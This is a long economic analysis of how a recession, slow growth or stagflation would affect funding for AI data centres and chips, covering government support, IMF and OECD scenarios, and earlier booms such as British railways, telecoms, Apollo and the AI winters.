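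Higher interest rates affect new loans at once and older fixed-rate loans only when the borrower has to refinance them. Neoclouds would suffer first, because they borrow heavily and have little other income. The yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in a year. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) says that most observers blame AI spending for the bulk of the rise. Baker is unsure, because investors may instead expect the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to keep short-term rates higher.

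One extra point of interest matters little for chips. To return 12%, a chip with a five-year life must earn 32% of its price each year after running costs, mostly to make up for its loss of value. If the required return rises to 13%, the chip must earn 33%, an increase of only 3%. The extra point matters more for a house, which might lose 2% of its value a year. If the owner's required return rises from 6% to 7%, the yearly cost rises from 8% to 9% of the price, an increase of 12.5%.

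This helps explain the third-quarter figures. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, while housing investment fell for the sixth time in seven quarters, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Rising rates could still hurt AI builders badly by lowering share prices or making lenders more cautious.

Share prices can fall within minutes. South Korea's main index, which includes large makers of memory chips, closed 5.5% lower on 13 October after investors sold AI-related shares across Asia. Lower prices take longer to affect funding, and the effect depends on who needs the money. After a 30% fall in its share price, a listed company must sell 43% more shares to raise the same amount, though a hyperscaler can wait or borrow instead.

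A developer that still depends on investors has less choice. But a private company's valuation usually changes only when it next raises money, so one that has just completed a funding round could carry on for many months. A company worth $1 trillion could raise $30 billion by selling 3% of its shares. At half that valuation it would have to sell 6%, which its existing owners could probably accept. The bigger danger is that investors who have lost money elsewhere refuse to buy at all.

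Nervous lenders withdraw first from the weakest borrowers, such as neoclouds and companies that build data centres without a financially strong tenant. The market for these borrowers' new bonds can close within days. But a builder that has already agreed a loan can usually keep drawing on it, so construction may continue for months after new lending stops. Lenders are showing early signs of caution. CoreWeave's borrowing costs have risen, and insurance against default costs more for large American AI companies than for other investment-grade borrowers, according to Al Bayan's account of the OECD report.

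One failure could quickly cause others, because AI companies "invest in, lend to, and buy from one another", according to the OECD, quoted in Common Dreams' *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (2026). A developer that runs out of money stops paying for compute, and the neocloud that supplied it may then cancel its chip orders and be unable to refinance its own debt. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, warns that such defaults could spread to private credit funds and banks. But a hyperscaler could buy the existing data centres cheaply and keep them running, so the main loss would be in new orders.

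### Three kinds of weak economy

These channels can work in different directions. The table gives the likely pattern in a recession caused by falling demand, a long period of slow growth, and stagflation.

| Channel | Recession, falling rates | Slow trend growth | Stagflation, rising rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, retail and cloud profits | Fall within months, then recover | Grow slowly for years | Lose value to inflation and higher costs |
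| Customers' technology budgets | Freeze for a year or so | Stay tight, but favour tools that save money | Shrink as energy and borrowing cost more |
| Interest rates | Fall | Usually stay low | Rise |
| Share prices | Fall sharply, may recover early | Depend on hopes for AI | Fall and may stay low |
| Loans to weak borrowers | Dry up at first | Remain available while money is cheap | Dry up for longer |

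In an ordinary recession, central banks cut interest rates and the strongest companies can soon borrow cheaply again, but they may not want to. In 2009, Google had the money to keep investing and its revenue still grew by about 9%, but it cut its capex by about two thirds, from $2.4 billion to $0.8 billion, because it didn't need the extra capacity.

In 2020, despite the recession, Amazon more than doubled its capex to about $40 billion, much of it for warehouses, as households shopped online during the pandemic. In 2023, capex at the five largest builders fell by 3% without a recession, after the Federal Reserve had raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. Whether technology spending rose or fell in these years depended on how demand for each company's services changed, which a recession alone doesn't determine.

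Slow trend growth is the mildest of the three for AI funding, at least at first. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) describes a long and broad slowdown in potential growth, the rate that economies can sustain, and projects that it will continue. If growth were one percentage point lower for five years, the economy would be about 5% smaller at the end, and advertising and retail revenue might be smaller by a similar amount. That is a modest loss for companies whose capital spending has grown nearly fivefold in four years. Low growth also tends to keep interest rates low, and investors who see few other growing businesses may put more money into AI.

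The harm would come later, when AI services had to earn enough to justify the equipment from customers whose own incomes had barely grown.

Stagflation would be the worst case. Profits would weaken while borrowing costs rose, and central banks could not cut rates without risking more inflation. Builders would have less money to spend on equipment that was becoming more expensive. AI spending itself makes stagflation more likely. The IMF says AI demand is adding to inflation and financial fragility, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). Baker notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, after falling for decades before the AI boom.

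The G20 countries, with inflation at 3.9% and interest rates already rising, are closer to stagflation than to the other two cases, but growth in the United States is not weak. If demand collapsed, central banks might cut rates more slowly than they did in 2009 or 2020, when inflation was low.

### Whether companies under pressure would buy more AI

A weak economy could also increase demand for AI. When sales fall, companies look for ways to cut costs, and wages are often their largest cost. The median Emburse customer spends about $25,000 a year on AI at the third-quarter rate. Most full-time American employees cost more than that, so a company that could use AI to do without one employee would usually save more than its whole AI budget.

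But a company whose sales have just fallen already has more staff than it needs, so it can lay people off without buying AI to replace them. Replacing them with AI takes time and money that managers may not want to commit in a crisis, and most firms would first have to redesign their work, which few have done. Laid-off workers also spend less, which reduces the retail and advertising income that pays for much of the AI build-out.

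The argument is more convincing for slow trend growth than for a sudden recession, because years of pressure on profits would give companies a reason and the time to reorganise. In a recession, they would probably freeze budgets first and replace workers later, so AI revenue might dip for a year and then grow faster.

There is no direct evidence on whether companies would replace workers with generative AI in a recession, because the tools have spread through companies only since late 2022 and the United States has not had a recession since then. The Emburse figures come from a period of strong growth, and Google's cut in 2009 shows only how a supplier responded to a recession.

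### What AI spending adds to growth

AI spending also supports the economy that funds it, but estimates of its contribution vary widely. Jefferies calculates that AI capex contributed 1.39 percentage points of the 2.1% growth in US GDP in the year to September, or about two thirds. Wachter and Wachter estimate that it contributed about one fifth of growth in 2025, or roughly 0.4 points.

Imports explain much of the difference. Suppose an American company buys a server for $100, of which $80 pays for imported parts. Investment rises by $100, but GDP measures only domestic production, so statisticians subtract the $80 of imports and GDP rises by $20.

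Jefferies' figure appears to count the whole $100. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) covers only the $80, reporting an estimate by the research firm Эйлер (Euler) that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off growth in the third quarter. Neither number gives the net effect, and one can't be subtracted from the other because Jefferies' figure covers a full year and Euler's covers a single quarter at an annual rate.

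*Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, compares AI-related investment and imports on the same basis. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to GDP as was subtracted for imported computers and chips, so the net effect was close to zero.

This calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which relies much more on American workers. It may also be too low for a single quarter if companies imported equipment that they had not yet installed, because such equipment counts as an import immediately but goes into inventories rather than investment. Inventories rose strongly in the third quarter, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), though the total covers all kinds of goods.

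A rough calculation suggests a net contribution to GDP growth of a few tenths of a percentage point. Growth depends on the increase in spending, and the five largest builders are spending about $374 billion more in 2026 than in 2025. Roughly a third of a data centre's cost goes on things other than computing equipment. If American producers received that entire share of the increase, it would come to $125 billion, or about 0.4% of GDP. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the building is abroad and some electrical equipment is imported. Kommersant reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics also predicted 0.4 points at the beginning of the year.

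On this estimate, AI accounts for at most about a fifth of US growth. If AI spending levelled off, its contribution to growth would drop to zero, even though companies would still be spending as much as before. If spending fell, it would subtract from growth.

GDP accounts don't include AI's effect on share prices among these contributions. Total real wages paid by American employers rose only 0.6% over the past year, too little to support the growth in consumer spending. *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*, a longer version of Baker's analysis in The National Memo, argues that richer households are probably spending more because of their stock market gains. If AI shares fell, these households could cut back, which would reduce advertising and retail profits.

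AI builders compete with the rest of the economy for workers and materials, and Baker finds that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. If AI spending dropped, some construction workers could build homes or factories instead, and lower interest rates would help to pay for them. This would partly offset the harm to the economy, but not immediately.

### The IMF and OECD scenarios

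The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (October 2026) includes an AI correction among several scenarios for risks to its main forecast. In this scenario, companies and investors become disappointed with AI's profits or its effect on productivity. AI investment falls sharply, and asset prices fall with it. By 2028, world GDP is 1.1% lower than in the main forecast, and US GDP is 1.8% lower.

These figures compare the size of the economy with the main forecast, so US output need not shrink. If the loss built up evenly over 2027 and 2028, US growth would be about 0.9 percentage points lower in each year, at about 1.4% instead of 2.3%. Petya Koeva Brooks, the IMF's deputy research director, said even this scenario was unlikely to cause a global recession.

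Most of the damage in the scenario must come from falling asset prices and their knock-on effects. AI capex is about 2.5% of US GDP, and perhaps a third of it pays for domestic production. If all AI capex stopped, the direct loss would be about 0.8% of GDP, less than half of the 1.8% loss in the scenario.

In an earlier IMF scenario, only a moderate fall in AI shares and tighter financial conditions reduced world growth by 0.4%, according to the IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026). The IMF warned that losses would be larger if technology investment also fell sharply.

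The OECD's scenario combines a stock market slump, investors demanding higher returns for taking risk, and high energy prices. Together they take 0.7 percentage points off world growth in 2027 and 0.6 points in 2028, which would leave the world economy about 1.3% smaller than in the OECD's main forecast. That is slightly more than the IMF's 1.1%, but the OECD includes an energy shock that the IMF treats separately. In the IMF's energy scenario, oil above $130 a barrel through the first quarter of 2027 takes half a point off world growth that year. Scarpetta said the OECD's combined shock was not a prediction.

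Both institutions mainly estimate how trouble in AI and financial markets would affect the economy. The IMF starts with a fall in AI investment and calculates the effect on GDP. The OECD adds energy prices, but its published result is also a loss of economic growth. Neither calculates how far a recession or several years of stagnation would reduce AI funding, so the 1.1% and the 0.7 points are not estimates of the cut in AI budgets.

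The cash figures for Moody's six companies give a rough idea of that cut. In the table, the companies spend all their cash after dividends plus whatever they can raise from outside sources. The calculation starts from capex of $800 billion and leaves out growth in their cash next year and any reserves they could use.

| Change in the companies' cash | Outside funding | Capex they can afford | Change from 2026 |
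|---|---|---|---|
| None | $156bn, as in 2026 | $800bn | 0% |
| −10% | $156bn | $736bn | −8% |
| None | None | $644bn | −20% |
| −10% | None | $580bn | −28% |

A 10% fall in cash would be severe for companies like these, but on its own would reduce capex by only 8%. Losing access to lenders and shareholders would reduce it by more than twice as much, but this is less likely for the strongest builders than for a company such as CoreWeave. In a recession with falling interest rates, Microsoft or Alphabet could probably borrow enough to replace the lost profits, if they still expected customers to need the capacity. In stagflation, they would have to pay more for the same loans while their own costs were rising.

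Even if their cash held steady and they raised as much outside funding as this year, the six companies could afford to spend only $800 billion in 2027, well below the $1 trillion or more that Moody's expects. Planned growth depends on their cash rising or on lenders and shareholders providing more each year, so a weak economy could make spending level off even if profits don't fall.

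## Whether governments would fill the gap

The five largest American builders spend about $800 billion a year on AI capex. If they cut that by 30%, they would spend about $240 billion a year less. Governments' direct spending on AI is so small that doubling it would replace little of the lost investment. Government loans and guarantees could replace much more, but only if legislators allowed them and companies still wanted to build.

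### What the United States spends

Research grants are the oldest kind of public AI funding. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a request of $2.8 billion for AI research across federal agencies in fiscal year 2026. For 2025, agencies planned to spend $3.3 billion, according to Federal Budget IQ, including $1.4 billion for related work in fields such as robotics and cybersecurity. The two figures may not cover the same work, so the difference isn't necessarily a cut.

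The White House's 2027 budget proposal included a smaller sum, $1.2 billion, for national AI supercomputers, and a 10% cut in non-defence research, according to Buntz's *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (2026). The government has also promised $5 billion for AI in science while expecting total research funding to fall, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. AI's share of government research funding is therefore growing.

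Companies pay for part of the AI spending that the government announces. In October, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer AMD pledged over $1 billion to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI for scientific research. The government was expected to add only $100 million, according to the Russian-language article *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). Such a programme would probably shrink if the companies ran short of money.

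The largest sums are in the military budget request for fiscal 2027. The Pentagon has requested $54.6 billion for autonomous warfare, up from $225.9 million in 2026, Breaking Defense (2026) reports. Much of this would buy things other than AI. DefenseScoop (2026) describes $53.6 billion of the request as money for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics". MeriTalk lists another $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a "sovereign AI arsenal" to be built over several years. The $46 billion may include a $4.2 billion line for military AI infrastructure, described in Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure*.

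Congress has to approve this money, and most of it depends on reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority. Only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the Pentagon's regular budget. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $102.5 billion through reconciliation for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". The other $53.6 billion and the $46 billion for the AI arsenal add up to nearly that much, $99.6 billion, so the arsenal probably depends on the same bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and any part that hasn't passed by then will need their votes.

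Tax relief is worth more to AI builders than the research budget. A 2025 law lets companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profits in the first year, instead of the usual 20%. At the 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys $100 of servers saves $21 in tax that year instead of $4.20. It would have saved the other $16.80 in later years anyway, so the benefit resembles an interest-free loan. If builders install $400 billion of equipment in the United States in a year, the rule postpones about $67 billion of tax. This support falls along with private spending, so companies that buy 30% less equipment postpone 30% less tax. The rule also does little for neoclouds that have no taxable profits.

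The government's lending powers are potentially much larger. The same 2025 law lets the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital lend up to $200 billion. The Department of War has requested $20 billion to cover the loans' expected cost, or about 10 cents per dollar lent. The loans are meant for industrial supply chains and critical technologies, and the request includes no specific amount for data centres.

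The government also owns shares in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. It had committed about $10 billion by February, including up to $8.9 billion for roughly 10% of the chipmaker Intel.

A government can take a stake in a company without putting new money into the industry. Trump obtained the Intel shares partly with grants that Congress had intended to give without taking ownership (Primack, 2026, *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*). If the government bought Nvidia shares from existing investors, Nvidia would receive nothing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed giving the government a 5% stake in his company, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Such a gift would entitle the public to part of any profits but wouldn't give OpenAI money to buy chips.

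### Announced totals elsewhere

Headline figures in other countries often include private money or cover many years. The sums below were all announced in 2025.

| Place | Announced total | Public part |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | €200bn, InvestAI initiative | €50bn; the rest is private pledges |
| United Kingdom | £31bn from American technology companies | None; the government separately budgeted £2bn over several years |
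| China | 1 trillion yuan (about $140bn) over 20 years, state-backed venture fund for AI and other technologies | Not fixed in advance; includes local-government and private money |
| Qatar | $20bn, joint venture with the investment firm Brookfield | Not disclosed |

The EU's €50 billion is also a target spread over several years. The European Commission's own AI programmes have spent about €1 billion a year. The comparable American announcement is Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Trump presented at the White House in January 2025. It had no federal funding, although one of its backers, MGX, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi.

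In China, the state itself pays for much of the construction. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese AI capital spending would reach 600–700 billion yuan that year, with about 400 billion ($56 billion) coming from the government. If private funding failed everywhere, the Chinese government would be the largest remaining funder. But its money would mostly support Chinese developers, who can't freely buy the best American chips.

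### How much a doubling would replace

To find the share of a 30% private cut that a doubling of public spending would replace, divide current public spending by the size of the cut:

*Share replaced = direct public spending ÷ (30% × private capex)*

With private capex of $800 billion, the cut is $240 billion. The answer depends on what counts as direct public spending on AI.

| US public spending counted | Amount | Share replaced by doubling it |
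|---|---|---|
| AI research planned for 2025 | $3.3bn | 1.4% |
| The same, plus proposed supercomputers and $4.2bn of military AI infrastructure | $8.7bn | 3.6% |
| Research, supercomputers and the whole $46bn AI arsenal in one year | $50.5bn | 21% |

The first row is the best estimate for existing programmes. The last row is very generous because Congress would have to approve the entire request and the Pentagon spend several years' money in a single year. If the Pentagon spread the $46 billion over five years, doubling the total would replace about 6% of the cut.

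Even these percentages overstate the help to frontier developers. Research grants go largely to universities and government laboratories, which don't train the most capable models. Military contracts may pay developers to run existing models, and some of the money goes to staff and software. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* argues that, in research generally, public and private funding do different jobs and one can't replace the other.

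The United States could still afford to replace the full $240 billion, which is about 0.75% of GDP and less than the $350 billion the Pentagon requested through reconciliation. But it is about 70 times the federal AI research budget, so Congress would have to create a new programme on a scale nobody in government has proposed.

### Why public support might rise

Rivalry with China is the argument most likely to persuade Congress to spend more. When technology executives called for slower development in September, Trump accused opponents of AI and data centres of a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). The defence request shows that officials will seek very large sums when they see a military purpose, but they made it during a boom, so it doesn't show what they would do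 in a slump.

A government might also rescue AI companies to stop their defaults from spreading to banks and other lenders. In 2008, Congress authorised the rescue of hundreds of banks for a similar reason. Rescuing AI companies would protect lenders and keep existing data centres running, but wouldn't necessarily pay for new ones.

In an ordinary recession, the government could also include data centres in a stimulus programme. Falling interest rates would make this cheaper. Stimulus would be much harder to justify in stagflation, when extra spending would push inflation higher.

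### Why it might fall too

Many governments would enter a downturn with heavy debts. The IMF's *Fiscal Policy under Pressure* (April 2026) puts global public debt at just under 94% of GDP in 2025 and projects that it will reach 100% by 2029. Primary deficits, which exclude interest payments, average 2.2% of GDP worldwide. The IMF expects this average to narrow by only half a percentage point by 2031, too little to stabilise the debt.

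In October, the IMF warned that high public debt, especially in advanced economies, increases the risk of a sharp rise in borrowing costs, The Straits Times reports. The IMF told governments to stop putting off fixing their finances. The recent surge in bond yields made this urgent, according to Business Standard's report on the same IMF forecasts.

The US government owes investors more than $30 trillion. One extra percentage point of interest on that debt would eventually cost over $300 billion a year, more than the $240 billion gap. The cost would build up over several years as the government replaced maturing bonds at higher rates. AI would also have to compete for money with defence, social programmes and help with energy bills.

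Many voters also oppose new data centres and worry about jobs, The Korea Times reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the industry had done "a terrible job of explaining themselves" and needed to rebuild public trust, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). He also blamed part of that month's fall in AI shares on investors' fear that Democrats would slow construction. Politicians whose constituents don't want data centres nearby would find it hard to vote to fund them.

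The Gulf states are less able to make up for a fall in AI investment than they were a year ago. Their sovereign wealth funds invest public money, often from oil and gas, and have become important backers of AI. MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority owns shares in Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns Humain, which builds data centres. The IMF now expects economic output in 2026 to shrink by 3.3% in Saudi Arabia, 3.9% in the United Arab Emirates and 15.6% in Qatar. In July, it expected Saudi Arabia's economy to grow by 1.7%.

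Qatar ships its liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz, while Saudi Arabia and the Emirates can send some of their oil around it by pipeline. Before the war, Qatar's economy produced about $220 billion a year, so a 15.6% contraction is a loss of roughly $34 billion. Its sovereign fund has more than $500 billion and could cover that loss without selling its AI shares. But a government that needs money at home may pay less into its fund or ask it to invest locally. Either change would first affect the developers that rely most on outside investors, perhaps just as private investors were withdrawing.

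### Who might provide a backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help finance AI chips. She soon withdrew the suggestion, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. A few days earlier, however, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. On $400 billion of investment, that credit would cost the government $140 billion, far more than the current tax relief.

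On 6 November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. "If one fails, others will take its place," he wrote of the leading developers (Asianet Newsable, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*). That argument holds if a single badly run company fails, but not if a credit crisis hits all of them at once. His statement also carries less weight since he left the post in March (Hindustan Times, *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*).

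The administration has since become more involved with individual companies. In November it pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Trump said afterwards that it was "probably not too late" to take a stake in the company, but he told CNBC that he was concerned about legal problems. When CBS asked Bessent whether trouble at Nvidia could spread, he said that the company was very profitable and that demand for its chips was nearly unlimited.

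For now, Nvidia is providing a private backstop. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease payments there, according to *Who's Going to Pay for the AI Boom?*, from the investment newsletter Banyan Hill. The federal government contributes by leasing land for the site. Nvidia would probably have to pay on these guarantees when AI companies were in trouble and its own chip sales were falling, so it is a weak guarantor in the kind of downturn that would make lenders want one.

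A public rescue has opponents on both the left and the right. House progressives have drafted a resolution against giving "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies that fail because of AI losses, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. The conservative commentator Horowitz, in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, argues that national security doesn't justify unlimited public money for companies that borrowed too much.

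Governments could also help without making direct payments. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe looser regulation, tax relief and protection from competition as "covert" bailouts. They count among these a bill on energy and permits that the Senate passed in November, and a move by financial regulators to exempt some data-centre debt from key requirements. Such measures can speed up construction or make borrowing easier, but a company that has lost its lenders would still need money.

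The Federal Reserve could act faster than Congress. With the Treasury's approval, it can lend to a broad group of companies in an emergency, though it can't create a programme to save one insolvent firm. In 2020, it offered to buy up to $750 billion of corporate debt but bought only about $14 billion, because the offer alone brought private lenders back. A similar programme would suit hyperscalers with good credit ratings but might exclude neoclouds.

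A government that guaranteed $240 billion of AI loans would have to set aside $24 billion if it expected to lose 10%, the loss rate that the Pentagon's figures imply for its own lending. It would need $60 billion if it expected to lose 25%, which is plausible for weak borrowers in a crisis. Either sum is much smaller than the spending it could support. But a guarantee would do little if companies had stopped building because demand was weak.

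## How earlier investment booms ended

Big technology booms have usually ended because companies built too much or the technology earned too little, and recessions have played a smaller part. The table covers two private building booms, one government programme, two periods when funders lost faith in AI, and the most recent dip in spending at the companies that now build AI data centres.

| Boom | Peak share of GDP | Fall from the peak | Recovery | Part played by a weak economy |
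|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7.3% in 1847 | 78% in five years | About 20 years | Probably sped up the fall |
| US telecoms | 1.2–1.5% in 2000 | 60% in two years | Partial by 2004 | Small; the recession came later |
| Apollo (all NASA spending) | 0.7% in 1966 | 45% in eight years | Never, after inflation | None at the start |
| AI research, 1970s | Below 0.01% | Unknown | About ten years in Britain | Little |
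| Expert systems, 1980s | About 0.02% | Unknown | Two decades or more | Little |
| Five largest AI spenders | 0.6% in 2022 | 3% in one year | One year | None, but interest rates rose |

The GDP shares for the two early AI booms are rough guesses, because nobody kept reliable totals.

### British railways in the 1840s

Private investors paid for almost all of Britain's railways. In 1847 they spent £43.9 million on railways, half of all investment in the country, according to figures in Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Spending the same share of GDP in the United States today would take about $2.3 trillion, nearly three times what the five largest AI builders are spending this year.

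| Year | Railway investment | Miles open | Total revenue | Revenue per mile | Business conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | £13.1m | 2,441 | £6.1m | £2,499 | Prosperity |
| 1846 | £30.0m | 3,036 | £7.5m | £2,470 | Prosperity |
| 1847 | £43.9m | 3,945 | £8.4m | £2,129 | Prosperity, then panic and recession |
| 1848 | £33.1m | 5,345 | £9.8m | £1,833 | Depression |
| 1849 | £24.8m | 6,032 | £11.4m | £1,890 | Depression, then revival |
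| 1850 | £13.1m | 6,621 | £12.7m | £1,918 | Prosperity |
| 1852 | £9.7m | 7,336 | £15.0m | £2,045 | Prosperity |

British railway share prices peaked in the summer of 1845, two years before spending did. Each line needed Parliament's permission. Work usually started about a year after that, and building took several more years. Parliament approved a record 4,538 miles in 1846, when share prices were already falling. Shareholders usually paid for their shares in instalments, so many still owed money after prices fell. Companies had also spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

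Food was expensive in 1847, a banking panic broke out, and the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 3% to 8%. This made money scarce and probably made railway investment peak sooner. But railway investment still fell by 47% in 1850, even though the economy had recovered by then.

The lasting problem was that railway companies opened new lines faster than traffic grew. Total revenue rose every year, but revenue per mile fell by 27% between 1845 and 1848. Odlyzko argues that investors already had reliable figures showing that demand would be too low, but ignored them for years.

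Railway investors had some reason to ignore the critics. An earlier railway boom had seemed to collapse in 1837, when share prices crashed and the economy fell into a depression. Yet railway investment more than tripled, from £3.3 million in 1836 to £11.0 million in 1839. Many of the new lines did well, and investors concluded that the pessimists had been wrong. Forecasters who have watched AI spending repeatedly pass predicted ceilings could make the same mistake of dismissing new warnings because earlier ones were wrong.

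Train travel and freight kept growing after the crash. Between 1847 and 1852, investment fell by 78% and revenue rose by 79%. Revenue per mile passed its 1845 level in 1856, but investment stayed at around £10 million a year until 1860. Odlyzko finds that a new boom in the 1860s was about as large as that of the 1840s in real terms, though considerably smaller relative to the economy.

Falling railway investment accounted for three quarters of the drop in total British investment between 1847 and 1850. GDP in current prices fell by 12%, but consumer prices fell by 28%, so the country was probably producing more in 1850 than at the peak of the boom.

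### Telecoms and the dot-com bust

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened American phone markets to more competition just as households were starting to use the internet. Capex at listed telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002, according to Doms (2004), *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment*. The 2000 total was about 1.2% of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecoms cycle at about 1.5% of GDP.

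Between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, companies increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States fivefold. Odlyzko (2003) estimates that new equipment also let each fibre carry 100 times as much data, so total capacity grew about 500-fold while demand grew only about fourfold. Most of the glut therefore came from better technology, and there would have been a glut even if companies had laid much less fibre.

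*Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) traces both the boom and the bust to changes in technology and regulation. These changes made the market very hard to forecast, and the forecasts that companies relied on turned out to be badly wrong.

The telecoms downturn began before the US recession, which started in March 2001. By September 2001, telecoms had been in decline for more than a year because supply had far outrun demand, the Dallas Fed found. The technology-heavy Nasdaq share index had peaked in March 2000. Spending on information technology, which includes computers, software and communications equipment, levelled off at about the same time and stayed level for another couple of quarters, according to Econbrowser's *Prospects for Computer Equipment Investment* (2025).

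The recession may have deepened the fall, but it doesn't explain most of it. A Federal Reserve model based on factors like equipment prices and interest rates predicted that IT investment would grow by 7.9% after inflation in 2001, but it fell by 7.8%. Doms roughly estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two thirds of the fall in IT spending that year and nearly all of the smaller fall in 2002.

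The bust was more a cause of the economy's weakness than a result of it. IT investment added about three quarters of a percentage point to US growth in 2000 and subtracted 0.4 points in 2001. *After the telecommunications bubble*, an OECD paper from 2003, concluded that restructuring at telecom companies had only a small effect on the economy but badly hurt their equipment suppliers. Its conclusion may be milder because it covers telecommunications, while Doms's figures cover all IT investment.

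Telecoms recovered slowly. According to Noam (2006), telecoms companies worldwide had built up more than $1 trillion of debt, and the industry stabilised only in 2004, well below its boom-year levels. IT investment as a whole recovered faster. It fell by 17% in 2001, barely changed in 2002 and grew by more than 15% in 2003, which brought it within 4% of its level at the end of 2000.

Internet traffic hardly reacted to the crash. Estimates from the University of Minnesota, listed in the archived Wikipedia article *Internet traffic*, show the main US networks carrying 20,000–35,000 terabytes a month in 2000 and 80,000–140,000 in 2002. Traffic therefore doubled each year while telecom capex fell by 60%. Odlyzko's *Internet Traffic Growth* (2003) also found that it was still growing at close to that rate. Over the next four years the Minnesota estimates rose by about 54% a year, which is slower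 but still fast. (Internet traffic grew much faster than the fourfold rise in total demand, probably because the total includes phone calls and other older services.)

The dot-com companies bought little of the IT equipment. Venture capital investment outside health care rose from nearly $18 billion in 1998 to nearly $98 billion in 2000. If the start-ups that received this money spent 5% of it on IT, as Doms assumes, they accounted for only 4.5% of the rise in IT spending in 2000 and about 7.5% of the fall over the next two years.

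### Apollo

The Apollo programme shows that a government can stop paying for a technology that works. NASA's spending peaked at $5.9 billion in 1966, about 0.7% of US GDP, three years before the first Moon landing. By 1974 it had fallen to $3.3 billion, a cut of almost two thirds after inflation.

The economy was strong when the cuts to NASA began. NASA's spending had fallen by 28% by fiscal 1969, when unemployment was below 4% and the next recession had not started. NASA had paid for most of the development and construction by then, and Congress had to fund the Vietnam War and new social programmes. Inflation was also rising, and in 1968 Congress combined a tax increase with a cap on federal spending.

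NASA cancelled the last three planned Moon landings in 1970, and astronauts last walked on the Moon in December 1972. Production of the Saturn V rocket stopped because NASA was its only customer. But integrated circuits, which Apollo's guidance computer used, kept improving after NASA's orders fell because the armed forces and private companies were also buying them.

Most AI chips have many buyers, so the technology would continue to improve if one large funder left. But a single very large training run, like a Moon mission, may need one funder willing to pay for all of it.

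### When funders gave up on AI

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill published a report on AI for the Science Research Council, which funded most of the field in Britain. He saw some promise in practical automation and computer models of the brain, but was much harsher about general-purpose robots and reasoning programs. He argued that these worked on toy problems but would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially. The council then cut its support and concentrated what remained at a few universities.

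The US military also became stricter about which research it funded. From 1969, Congress required Pentagon research to have a direct military use, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later declined to extend a large speech recognition programme that had disappointed it.

The recession of the mid-1970s made money tighter but came too late to explain these decisions. Lighthill's report appeared before the oil shock of October 1973, and he based his argument on the field's results. British funding recovered in 1983, when the government started the £350 million Alvey programme because it feared falling behind Japan. Researchers still hadn't solved the problems that Lighthill described.

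Private companies led the next boom, in expert systems, which were programs that applied thousands of rules collected from human specialists. The best known, XCON, checked computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. By the mid-1980s, American companies were spending perhaps $1 billion a year on expert systems and the specialised computers that ran them.

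The market for those computers collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for less. Many expert systems were also expensive to maintain, because each change in the business meant rewriting rules, and the systems failed on cases their developers hadn't foreseen. DARPA cut its AI funding again at about the same time. Weak growth had almost nothing to do with these declines, since the US economy grew by about 3.5% in 1987 and 4% in 1988, and the next recession didn't start until 1990.

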